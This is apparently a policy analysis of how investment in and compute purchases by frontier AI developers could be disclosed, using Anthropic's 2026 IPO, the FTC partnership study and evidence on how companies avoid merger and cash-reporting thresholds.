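Amazon's 14.7% stake is 1.92 billion shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, so Anthropic has roughly 13 billion shares in all. About 43% are Class N and 57% are Class A, the voting shares that the public can buy. Other investors hold the remaining third of Class N, about 15% of the company. The prospectus individually lists holders with less than 5% of the total only if they are taking part in the sale.

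The projection assumed that Anthropic would sell 801 million new shares at $74, but it sold about 956 million at $83, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Amazon's and Google's final stakes were therefore probably a little smaller than projected, at around 14.6% and 13.5%. At the offer price, their shares were worth about $159 billion and $148 billion.

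The total number of shares can also be disputed. HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* put Anthropic's value at $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", a count that includes stock options and restricted stock. Amazon's existing shares are 10.6% of the larger total. This may explain why Infobae reports that Amazon has a 14.7% stake despite a contractual ownership cap of 12%. The contract presumably uses a broader count than the ownership table. A disclosure law would have to specify which count to use.

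### Which stakes the rules cover

The table adds a third investor with 3% of Anthropic, about 395 million shares worth $33 billion, and applies three of the ownership rules to all three investors. The New York columns treat non-voting shares as an interest in the company, although the law is unclear on whether they count as one.

| Stake | Value at $83 a share | 5% rule for voting shares | New York, if Anthropic were private | New York, now that it is listed | Merger notification |
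|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 14.7% | $159 billion | No | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon with all notes converted, 23.8% | $289 billion | No | Yes | No | No |
| Google, 13.7% | $148 billion | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3%, all Class A | $33 billion | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless passive |
| 3%, all Class N | $33 billion | No | No | No | No |

The 5% rule covers only the 3% holder with voting shares, because it measures a holding as a percentage of its share class, not of the whole company. A 3% stake in Anthropic, held entirely in Class A, is about 5.2% of that class. The holder would have to report even though it has only 2.6% of the votes, because the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes. If only half its stake were in Class A, it would hold 2.6% of that class and would not have to report.

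A sale by Amazon could also bring a smaller holder under the rule. If Amazon sold a third of its shares to one unaffiliated fund, those shares would become Class A. The fund would own about 4.9% of Anthropic but 7.8% of Class A, and it would have to file even though Amazon did not have to when it held three times as many shares.

It is unclear whether New York's test covers the founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the prospectus lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, including some stock options, for each of the seven founders. Together, these make up about 13% of the stock. The founders' joint company has just over half of the general votes. A listed Anthropic must name only that company if New York counts votes, and does not have to name anyone if the state counts capital.

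New York's requirement that private developers list former owners can also produce odd results. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX held roughly 8% of Anthropic until its estate sold the stake in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment, a marketplace for private shares. If Anthropic had stayed private, its first statement might have had to name the FTX estate, which no longer had any connection to the company, but not a current investor with 3%.

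Merger notification has by far the lowest threshold of the three. At $83 a share, its $133.9 million threshold equals about 1.6 million Class A shares, or 0.012% of Anthropic. Yet Amazon could own 23.8% of the company in Class N shares without having to notify anyone under the merger notification law.

### Percentages and dollars

A percentage shows how much of a company an investor owns, while a dollar figure shows how much money is involved. They diverge as companies grow:

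| Value of the developer | Value of a 5% stake | What $1 billion buys |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $25 million | More than the whole company |
| $5 billion | $250 million | 20% |
| $50 billion | $2.5 billion | 2% |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | 0.1% |

If a developer is worth $1 trillion, an investor could put $49 billion into it and stay under a 5% threshold. Few investors have that much to spend on one company, so the threshold covers almost nobody. Nvidia, for example, agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's Class N shares alongside the public offering, according to Observer. That is about 0.9% of the company. The chip manufacturer TSMC agreed to buy $500 million, or less than 0.05%. An official studying the links between developers and their suppliers would want to know about both purchases.

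A dollar threshold also misses large stakes in small laboratories. Suppose an investor pays $40 million for 40% of a laboratory worth $100 million. The investor may be able to choose the laboratory's managers or block a sale, but neither a $1 billion threshold nor merger notification would cover the investment. If the laboratory later became important, the public record would not show who had controlled it in its early years.

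A rule could avoid both problems by requiring a report from anyone who holds either 5% of a developer or a stake worth $1 billion. The 5% test should apply separately to capital and votes, so that it covers both Amazon and a founder with few shares but many votes. The law would still have to limit which developers it covers, perhaps to those that have bought enough compute to pass the purchase threshold. Otherwise every investor with 5% of a small software company might have to file.

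The dollar test would add a manageable number of filers. Asianet Newsable lists eight financial investors reported to have put at least $1 billion into Anthropic, including Singapore's GIC with $4.5 billion, Coatue with $4.75 billion and Sequoia with $3 billion. Amazon and six of the companies in the private placement bring the total to 15, whereas only Amazon and Google among outside investors meet a 5% test on capital. The press may have missed others, and managers of index funds would also have to file now that Anthropic is listed. Index funds buy shares automatically and seek no special rights, so a short annual form would be enough for them.

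Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron each agreed to buy exactly $1 billion of shares in the private placement. Considered on its own, each purchase would fall under a threshold of "at least $1 billion" but not one of "more than $1 billion".

A drafter must also choose between the price paid and the current value. Spark Capital reportedly invested $777 million in Anthropic and had a stake worth $7 billion. That stake would be below a $1 billion threshold at the price paid and far above it at current value. But market value can change without any action by the investor. Amazon's existing shares gained about $27 billion between the offering and the first day's close at $97. The simplest approach would be to test the price paid at each purchase and the value once a year. An investor could then calculate the size of its stake on known dates instead of watching the share price every day.

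### Should an investor's rights count too?

The size of a stake is a weak guide to influence when the investor has negotiated special rights. American securities law already requires company insiders to report their trades because of their position, whatever the size of their stake. In *Form 4*, Rao (2026), Anthropic's chief financial officer, reported exercising options on 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each on 27 November and selling the same number for about $75 million. He still held about 2 million shares directly, roughly 0.015% of the company. A passive outside fund could hold a hundred times as many shares without having to report each trade.

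The best evidence about the rights of outside investors comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships. It acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study business practices without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The FTC asked for the agreements, the reasons behind them, their effects on governance and product releases, the companies' own analyses of competition, and anything they had told other governments on these subjects.

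The companies supplied information until September 2024, and staff published the results in January 2025 as the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The report gave these sums, which came from public sources:

| Partnership | Invested | Cloud spending pledged to the investor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any pledge tied to the latest $4 billion |
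| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The confidential documents revealed more about rights. At least one agreement let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. The FTC cautioned that investors used these rights to varying degrees, and that some rights could affect a developer's daily work more than others. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

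Exclusivity took several forms. OpenAI had used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider since 2019. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model through its own service before releasing it on its investor's cloud, or offer better models on its own service to attract customers. A clause like this can affect a developer's business more than a few per cent of the votes would.

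The agreements also gave cloud companies, to varying degrees, information that an ordinary shareholder would not get, including model specifications, development methods, and performance and financial data. At least one company saw its partnership as a "bridge" to learning how to build frontier models itself. Multiple agreements also included revenue sharing. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion, yet staff knew of no public disclosure of what kind of ownership Microsoft had. A test that counted only shares could therefore miss a right to tens of billions of dollars.

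The report is hard to use for assessing a particular investor because staff combined or anonymised much of the evidence to protect trade secrets. Readers often learn that "at least one" partnership had a right, but not which partnership it was. The report is also a single study of a fast-changing market. Amazon, for example, invested another $4 billion in November 2024, after the companies had finished answering the orders.

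Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted to publish the report because Congress, state officials and the public "deserve to understand how these partnerships work". But in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, he dissented from the report's fifth section, in which staff discussed how the partnerships might affect access to compute and talent, the cost of changing suppliers, and the use of sensitive information. He called this speculation because the study had lasted less than a year and covered only three partnerships. He wrote that readers should skip the section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism".

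Ferguson was right that three partnerships cannot show how investment affects competition across the industry, and staff had given similar warnings. His objection does not weaken the evidence about what the contracts contained. If anything, it supports a rule that requires disclosure of contract terms and leaves others to predict their effects. His vote to publish also suggests that commissioners could agree that such information was valuable while disagreeing about what it meant.

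A rule could require investors to report, whatever the size of their stake, if they receive a board or observer seat, a veto or right to consultation, advance notice of major decisions, unpublished technical information, exclusivity, or a share of revenue. The definitions would have to be narrow. Venture investors routinely receive financial statements, so a rule that covered all non-public information would produce many reports of little interest. For information rights, access to model weights or training methods is a better test.

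Even this list would not fully describe Amazon's position. Amazon has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board, but it sells Anthropic compute and resells its models. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces provided about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). An investor should have to report commercial contracts that important alongside its shares.

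### Convertible notes

A note that converts into shares at $2 or $5 when the share price is $83 is a loan mainly in form. Until it converts, the holder has a creditor's claim if the company fails and can still take the shares if it succeeds. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that Anthropic's notes were already "de facto converted" to explain why he disregarded most of the company's $80 billion loss for the first half of the year, which came from revaluing the notes as its shares rose. The same reasoning supports counting such notes as part of an investor's stake.

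The loan amount is a particularly poor measure of an investor's stake. Amazon held $6.2 billion of outstanding notes, according to NDTV Profit. If it had converted everything it still held after the offering, it would have received about 1.56 billion more shares, worth $129 billion at the offer price. A dollar threshold should therefore use the value of the shares whenever that exceeds the debt.

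A percentage test has to add the converted shares to the total number of shares as well as to the investor's holding. Adding 1.56 billion shares to Amazon's 1.92 billion gives 3.48 billion, and adding them to Anthropic's 13.06 billion gives 14.62 billion. Dividing the first total by the second gives 23.8%, the figure in the prospectus. Counting everyone else's options and restricted stock as well would reduce Amazon's stake to roughly 18% or 19%. The first method is better for disclosure because the investor can calculate its percentage from its own contracts and a published share count.

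An ownership cap should reduce an investor's measured stake only if the investor cannot remove the cap alone. Otherwise, investors could choose how large a stake to report by declining to waive a cap and excluding the notes above it. Amazon "has elected not to waive" its cap, according to the filing quoted by Asianet Newsable, and this wording suggests that it had a choice.

An investor can keep its shareholding below a set level by taking notes in place of some shares. Google contracted to buy $10 billion of shares in the private placement, but if the full purchase would have taken it over an ownership threshold, it would have received fewer shares and a note for the rest. Infobae reports Google's cap as 14.99%. A disclosure rule with a 15% threshold that ignored notes might never apply to Google, however much it invested.

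Some notes have no fixed conversion price. Broadcom, for example, may receive up to $42 billion in notes that could convert into Anthropic shares at 85% of the market price. At a market price of $83 a share, the full amount would convert into about 595 million shares, or 4.3% of the enlarged company. At $40, it would convert into 1.24 billion shares, or 8.6%. A fall in Anthropic's share price could therefore push Broadcom past a 5% threshold. The holder should report the dollar amount of such notes and the conversion formula when it receives them.

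### Funds and their clients

Investment funds can hide a large investor or split one decision-maker's stake into small parts. Suppose a manager runs five funds that each hold $300 million in the same developer. No single fund reaches a $1 billion threshold, but the manager decides when all five buy, sell and vote. The rule should attribute the full $1.5 billion to the manager.

Suppose a fund exists only to hold $2 billion of one developer's shares, and one client supplied $1.5 billion of the money. The manager controls the shares, but the client bears three-quarters of any gain or loss. If only the manager reports, officials learn the fund's name but little about where the money came from. The client should count its $1.5 billion as well, and both reports should identify the fund so that officials don't add the two amounts and get $3.5 billion.

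Looking through every fund to its clients would be far too much work, since a large index fund may have millions of them. The duty could apply only to funds with more than, say, a quarter of their assets in one developer, and to clients who supplied at least 10% of the fund's money. A client could still divide its investment among several managers, none of whom would know the total, so the client should have its own duty to add up everything it holds through such funds.

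### State-owned investors

A government can invest through a sovereign fund, a public pension fund and a state-owned company at once. If these held 2%, 1.5% and 1.8% of a developer, each would be below 5%, but the state would have an interest in 5.3%. A stake of that size in Anthropic would be worth about $58 billion at its offer price.

The 5% rule for voting shares would combine the stakes of three government-controlled investors only if they had agreed to act together, which is difficult to prove when the same ministry appoints all their directors and can give instructions in private. A disclosure rule could instead add together the stakes of all investors that a government owns or controls. Some public pension funds make their own decisions and could say so in the report, but the official should see the combined figure first.

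Stakes held by investors from different countries should be counted as one only if the investors have agreed how to vote, when to buy or sell, or how to share information from the developer. GIC of Singapore and Qatar's state fund have both invested in Anthropic, as have private investors, but buying shares in the same company, or even in the same funding round, does not show that investors act together. Each investor should have to disclose any such agreement, including informal ones, and certify that it has listed them all.

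For state-owned investors, a dollar threshold probably matters more than a percentage. GIC's investment is large enough to interest an official concerned with foreign funding, but GIC does not appear among the holders of 5% or more.

### Investment that returns as compute sales

A filer should report the full investment and the full compute purchase, without subtracting one from the other. When a cloud company invests in a developer that buys its compute, some of the money returns to the cloud company as payment. According to the FTC's figures, Anthropic had pledged to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested in Anthropic. If a rule subtracted that spending from the investment, Google's investment would appear negative, even though Google still had its shares and Anthropic still had the compute.

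Companies may say that the two deals are unrelated. At least one cloud company told the press that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract. But the internal documents suggested that multiple companies saw a link. One company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among the strategic reasons for its partnership. The same evidence included a calculation that the investor's risk was limited, because it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself if the developer failed. A legal test that required proof of the companies' intentions would be hard to apply. It would be easier to require both contracts from any investor that also supplies compute, whether or not the companies negotiated them together.

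An investor can also contribute cloud credits instead of cash, and their value depends on the price charged for the compute. Google publicly offered discounts of about 56% on certain AI chips to customers who committed for three years. At that discount, $1 billion in credits, spent at list price, would buy compute that other customers could get for $440 million. Documents in the study showed that some partners received considerably larger discounts than some of those advertised. The report should therefore give the number of chip-hours as well as the dollar value, so an official can compare the investment with the purchaser's filing.

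Disclosures should list payments that depend on future events separately from money already invested. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to NDTV Profit. The total rises to $28 billion if a rule also counts financing tied to capacity milestones, and to $48 billion if it adds Amazon's option to invest more. Only the $13 billion is certain, but the larger totals show how much influence Amazon may have over Anthropic's plans.

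Leaving out later payments can also keep a deal below a threshold. The FTC report cites an earlier study of 616 transactions that five large technology companies had made without having to file a merger notification. Nine more of these would have exceeded the law's size threshold if it had counted deferred or contingent payments. That is a small share, but an investor that wanted to avoid reporting could easily defer most of the payment.

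Some of the largest sums never reach the developer as an investment. capefearadvisors described a company with about $35 billion of debt that bought Google's chips and leased them to Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. The details were spread across four other companies' filings. A guarantee is not a stake, so Broadcom should report the $29 billion separately under Anthropic's name, where a financial supervisor could easily find it.

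## What do older reporting thresholds show about avoidance and ageing?

Congress raised the US merger-notification threshold sharply in 2001, and federal investigations of the newly exempt deals almost stopped. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has been the same since 1972. Banks and other businesses now file about 21 million of these reports a year, and investigators never open most of them. A compute or investment threshold could have similar problems, since companies may rearrange a purchase to stay below it and its real level will shift as prices and chips change.

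### What happened when the merger threshold rose

Before February 2001, companies generally had to notify the government of mergers worth more than about $15 million. Congress then raised the figure to $50 million but left the law on which mergers are illegal unchanged. The economist Thomas Wollmann used this change in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) to study what notification does. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) gives these yearly averages:

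| | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications of newly exempt deals | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations of newly exempt deals | 160 | 12 |
| Notifications of larger deals | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations of larger deals | 286 | 250 |
| Newly exempt mergers, reported or not | 2,128 | 1,595 |

The government could still challenge an exempt merger, but it had to find out about it some other way, and it rarely did.

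The total number of mergers fell after the boom of the late 1990s, so the raw counts cannot show whether companies took advantage of the exemption. Wollmann therefore compared mergers within an industry, which are more likely to harm competition, with mergers across industries. Among newly exempt deals, the two types rose and fell together before 2001, but mergers within an industry became relatively more common afterwards. There was no similar change among larger deals. Wollmann estimated that the exemption led to about 324 more mergers between competitors each year. Excluding deals above $150 million lowers the estimate to 235, and excluding software companies lowers it to 241, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

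Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted Wollmann's method but disputed that the extra mergers were necessarily harmful. Wollmann counted companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, but these codes are very broad. In 52 of 80 old price-fixing cases that Stapp cited, the industry was at least 100 times larger than the market the cartel had apparently covered. Some companies may also have merged simply because merging had become cheaper and less uncertain.

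Wollmann's later study, *How to Get Away with Merger*, examined about 4,000 changes of ownership at US dialysis clinics from 1996 to 2017, roughly half of which were exempt from notification. When a reportable purchase would have left very little local competition, the government forced the buyer to sell clinics in nearly 90% of cases. For exempt purchases, the rate was close to zero, even when one company ended up with a local monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly reduced competition, patients' survival rate fell by two percentage points from 86%.

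Wollmann estimated that requiring notification of every dialysis merger would have brought benefits of $2.1 billion and cost the government $10 million. The cost figure excludes companies' filing costs, though these could hardly close the gap. Dialysis is an unusual business, however, because patients need a clinic nearby. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* follows the 2001 change over two decades and also links it to more same-industry deals and more repeat buyers, but the patterns differ greatly between manufacturing and services.

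Companies also became more secretive about deals they no longer had to report. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann looked at more than 123,000 mergers and found that the buyer had not published the price in about 60% of them. After 2001, mergers without a published price increased by nearly 50% relative to the rest. Law firms had warned clients that an announcement could alert the authorities. If compute buyers behaved the same way, a high threshold could deprive officials of some of the press releases and public filings they now rely on, as well as the reports themselves.

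### Staying just below the line

A company can also avoid notification by adjusting the deal. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the merger threshold. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the cluster moved with the threshold each year in their data for 2001 to 2019, as they explained on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021). They found no cluster among hotel and property deals, which are always exempt, or just below the following year's threshold.

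The annual change in the threshold made the clustering easier to see. Wollmann's data included 293 deals at exactly $50 million but only a handful at slightly higher or lower prices, because negotiators like round numbers. With a threshold of $50 million, nobody could distinguish that habit from avoidance. A legislature that wants to detect avoidance later should therefore avoid a round-number threshold, either by choosing a different figure or by using an index.

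The deals just below the reporting threshold more often included earnouts, which are later payments that depend on how the business performs. Earnouts give the buyer more discretion over how it values the deal. The sellers' chief executives were also more likely to get jobs with the buyer. Sellers may have accepted lower prices because they gained in these other ways.

Companies also stay below thresholds to avoid disclosure rules, even when no regulator can block anything. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) studied listed American companies from 1994 to 2018. Several disclosure and audit rules applied only above a certain public float, which is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. The researchers found that companies clustered below the limits of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million while each was in force, but not before. Companies near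 a limit mostly reduced their float by replacing shares with debt, and did not change their operations.

The size of this effect is disputed. *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* reports only modest clustering at the $75 million limit, nearly all of it before 2010. Either way, companies far above a limit have little reason to shrink to get under it. Similarly, a laboratory that wants 17,000 H100s might buy only 16,000 to stay under a threshold of 260 million TPP, but one that wants 100,000 would not.

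#### A record penalty

An authority can respond to suspected avoidance by arguing that separate deals are one transaction. In July 2024 the medical-device company Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical from Genesis MedTech for $115 million, below the $119.5 million notification threshold, according to Proskauer's *FTC Reaches $12 Million Settlement Over Alleged HSR Act Violations*. Edwards also invested $25 million in Genesis. The FTC argued that the investment was part of the same bargain, which would bring the total to $140 million. It relied partly on an email that contained the terms of both deals, as Weil's *Mind the Threshold* explains.

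Under the law's anti-avoidance clause, if companies structure a deal to escape notification, the duty to file depends on "the substance of the transaction", according to Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR*. Edwards agreed in July 2026 to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, together the largest penalty ever for a missing merger filing. Edwards told MedTech Dive that it had complied with the law. The case settled without an admission of wrongdoing, so no court has decided whether the FTC was right.

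Lawmakers have an answer to each common form of avoidance:

| What the company does | Rule that answers it | Existing or proposed example |
|---|---|---|
| Splits a purchase into instalments | Add up transactions over time, or count everything held | Merger notification counts shares the buyer already owns |
| Spreads it among related companies | Add up affiliates | The FRONTIER Act combines affiliates' revenue and spending over 36 months |
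| Moves part of it into a linked deal | Anti-avoidance clause | The merger law looks at the substance of the transaction |
| Replaces what the rule measures with something similar | Count close substitutes | The outbound-investment rule counts convertible notes |

Aggregation rules are easier to enforce than anti-avoidance clauses, because an official needs only the figures. An anti-avoidance clause covers arrangements that the drafters did not foresee, but the authority usually has to show what the companies intended, which took two years in the Edwards case.

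### What happened to the cash reports

Cash reporting uses both approaches. The Treasury added the rule for combining a day's transactions in 1987. A customer can still get around that rule by spreading deposits over several days, but doing so to avoid a report is called structuring and is a separate federal crime, even if the customer earned the money legally. A bank that suspects structuring must file a suspicious activity report, which describes the behaviour as well as the amount.

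GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that financial institutions reported more than 900,000 structuring activities in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Structuring means splitting cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Many investigators told GAO that criminals know about the threshold and that trying to avoid it makes them easier to catch. The threshold therefore produces useful information about people who never appear in an ordinary cash report. Compute reports might have a similar benefit if sellers had to report orders that a customer seemed to have split.

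However, adding transactions together has been burdensome. Some banks collect identification from people depositing as little as $500, in case later deposits take the day's total above $10,000. One bank described reports naming more than 750 people or businesses. Investigators said such reports can combine unrelated transactions and hide the money trail. For compute, listing each purchase separately under the total would avoid this problem.

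#### How many reports anyone reads

Financial institutions filed more than 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law-enforcement agencies opened 5.4% of them through the Treasury's main portal during that period. Some agencies also search copies on their own systems. GAO counted both kinds of access for 2023 alone and found that agencies opened less than 3% of the ten-year total that year. These figures are imprecise because an investigator can read a summary without opening the report, or download thousands of reports at once and ignore most of them.

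A report that nobody opens can still be useful, because investigators search the whole collection for a suspect's name. In GAO's survey of agencies with direct access to the reports, an estimated 91% called them important to their work. But 90% said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said doing so would have been about as efficient. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), who strongly defend the reports, started only about 35 cases a year from them between 2020 and 2022.

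The cost to filers is uncertain too. The Treasury's figures imply about $3.40 per report, or $71 million for the 20.9 million reports filed in 2023. Some banks and credit unions put the cost at $10 to $81 per report, which would bring the total to between $209 million and $1.7 billion.

GAO has been recommending fewer reports for more than 30 years. *Money Laundering* (1994) concluded that the number could fall substantially without harming law enforcement, and that the volume had made analysis slow and expensive. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008) looked at exempting more customers, after banks had filed over 15 million reports in 2006. Yet an estimated 76% of agencies in the latest survey thought that a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime. Filers pay most of the cost and investigators get the benefit, so they were never likely to agree on a threshold.

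### How fast a threshold ages

Inflation gradually extended the $10,000 cash-reporting rule from very large sums to the weekly takings of grocery shops and petrol stations. By 2023, it took $72,880 to buy what $10,000 had bought in 1972. A threshold adjusted for inflation would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in each year since 2014, and a $20,000 threshold would have cut it by 65% in 2023.

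Chip progress has a similar effect on a fixed compute threshold, but much faster. Measured by its highest TPP, Nvidia's new Rubin chip is about 8.8 times as fast as the H100 of four years earlier, an increase of roughly 72% a year. A threshold of 260 million TPP equals 16,400 H100s but only about 1,860 Rubin chips. After another four years at that rate, about 210 chips would reach it.

Newer chips also cost more, so the dollar cost of reaching the threshold falls more slowly. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two to two and a half years, as Sastry and colleagues reported, the annual cost of renting enough compute to reach the threshold would fall from about $300 million to between $53 million and $75 million in five years. At that rate, a fixed compute threshold would lose as much of its real value in six or seven years as the cash threshold lost in 51.

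The largest developers are growing even faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. A threshold equal to all the compute OpenAI used at the start of that period would have been about 6% of its total by the end.

A threshold can also become too high over time. A fixed limit on annual spending lets a company acquire more and more compute without reporting, because each dollar buys more. A compute threshold meant to catch models with a particular ability also becomes too high as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach that ability. A threshold of 260 million TPP can therefore become too low to single out the largest companies even as it becomes too high to catch everyone who could train a dangerous model.

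A threshold can become outdated in what it measures as well as in its level. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024) showed in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* that merger tests based on the book value of assets miss thousands of deals. This is because accounting rules leave most intangible assets, such as knowledge a company has developed itself, off the balance sheet. Changing the limit would not have fixed that. A compute threshold that counted only 16-bit operations would have the same problem, because it would miss operations at other precisions.

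### Four ways to keep a threshold current

A legislature can fix a level, tie it to an index, cover a set number of the largest holders, or let an agency review it. The table applies each method to a threshold of 260 million TPP, assuming the same growth in compute per dollar:

| Method | After five years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | Still 260 million TPP, at about a fifth of the original cost | Covers more and more ordinary buyers |
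| Index based on compute per dollar | 1.0 to 1.5 billion TPP, at about the original cost | Exempts clusters that used to be covered |
| Largest 20 holders | Always 20 filers, at whatever size they have reached | Companies don't know their rank |
| Agency review | Whatever the agency decides | The agency may be late or do nothing |

The merger notification threshold has risen and fallen automatically with national income since 2005. After the financial crisis, it fell from about $65 million to $63 million in 2010. But national income usually grows faster than prices, so the threshold has tended to rise in real terms, and most deals now escape review, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog article.

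The choice of index matters even more for compute. If the threshold rose with the speed of the best chip, moving from the H100 to Rubin would raise it from 260 million to 2.3 billion TPP. A company with 100,000 H100s, or 1.6 billion TPP, would no longer have to report, although it could still perform 10^26 operations in about a month. This index would therefore suit a register of the leading companies, but not an effort to find everyone able to train a frontier model.

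Indexing could also make it harder to prove intent, because the threshold would change every year. Homeland Security investigators told GAO that raising the cash threshold might make it harder to show that a suspect knew about it. This is a concern for individuals with cash, but less so for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips, because its lawyers can check the current threshold.

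Requiring reports only from the largest holders would keep the number of reports stable, but each company would need to know what its rivals owned. If only the three largest AI developers had to report, neither Anthropic nor Meta's laboratory could have been sure at the end of 2025 which of them had to file. Epoch AI's central estimates rank Anthropic third and Meta's laboratory fourth, but the ranges overlap too much to settle the order. An agency could solve this by collecting brief reports from a larger group and then asking the top 20 for details. This would still miss new laboratories because they start small.

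### The FRONTIER Act's one-way clause

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision with reasons. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation was published and would apply only to later obligations.

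However, the official could only raise the thresholds. The same clause requires levels that best separate the models and developers that present catastrophic risk from those that don't, taking into account better algorithms, better hardware, costs and inflation. Inflation is a reason to raise a dollar threshold, but better algorithms are often a reason to lower a compute threshold, because a smaller training run can then produce an equally dangerous model. If the official concluded that 10^26 operations had become too high, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold.

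One argument for the restriction is that an agency able to lower the thresholds could extend its own powers to small companies without a vote in Congress, and those companies would have to plan for the possibility. The restriction also suits a purchase threshold meant to cover only the largest buyers, since chip progress keeps making such a threshold too low. It suits early warning less well, because if the first threshold turned out to be too high, as the 2023 order's arguably was, the agency could not lower it.

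An agency that is required to review a threshold may still fail to do it. Congress told the Treasury to finish reviewing the cash-report threshold by January 2022, but it still hadn't done so in July 2024, and officials blamed competing priorities. The FRONTIER Act sets a deadline but no consequence for missing it. A safer clause would let the agency raise or lower the threshold within fixed limits, and would adjust it automatically by an index if the agency missed its deadline.

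### Why AI may turn out differently

All this evidence comes from rules with many more filers. Companies reported 2,006 transactions under the merger law in fiscal year 2025, according to National Law Review's *Annual HSR Report* (2026). A compute threshold of 260 million TPP might cover only about a hundred owners, and one analyst could read all their reports. The unread cash reports are therefore a poor argument against a high compute threshold, and a better one against a very low threshold that could cover thousands of buyers.

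The small numbers also make avoidance harder to measure. Kepler and colleagues could detect a 40% excess because they had many years of deals. If an agency expected five compute buyers in the range just below its threshold and found seven, that would also be a 40% excess, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Compute buyers would probably have less reason to avoid a report than merging companies do. A merger filing can lead the government to block the deal, whereas a disclosure rule would let the purchase go ahead. Filing would also cost very little compared with the chips. The main motive for avoiding a report would be secrecy, particularly about plans a company wanted to hide from rivals. That motive would be weaker if the agency kept the filings confidential.

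A missing report would matter more for compute purchases than for mergers, though. A merger that escapes notice among 2,000 usually affects a single market, while a buyer that stays just below the threshold, out of only a hundred, could be the new laboratory that the rule was meant to find. But with so few companies to watch, officials could ask each one near the threshold what it planned to buy next.

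## Should these thresholds exist, and who should see the filings?

Outsiders can already learn a good deal about the largest compute buyers. Epoch AI estimated five developers' computing power from public information, and Anthropic's prospectus gave dollar figures for its main contracts. A reporting duty is worthwhile only if it would give officials or the public information they can't get from such sources, export licences or developers' voluntary agreements with the government.

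### What a filing would add

Federal officials depend largely on companies' cooperation to learn about unreleased frontier models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). President Trump also set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models in an executive order of 2 June 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Both arrangements concern models, so officials may learn little until a developer has something to test, whereas a report of a chip order could reach them a year or more earlier.

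How useful a filing is as early warning depends on the buyer. A report of another large order by OpenAI would give officials an exact figure for something they already knew roughly from the press. But if a laboratory with no model, no listed shares and no agreement with the center ordered 20,000 chips, the report might be the government's first sign that the laboratory existed. The case for early warning therefore depends mostly on little-known companies, and it weakens as the threshold rises.

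Export licence records don't show what happens after approval. In November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of chip licences for China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent, but that none had shipped by then. Someone who read only the licences might have thought the buyers already had the chips, whereas sellers' delivery reports would have shown no deliveries.

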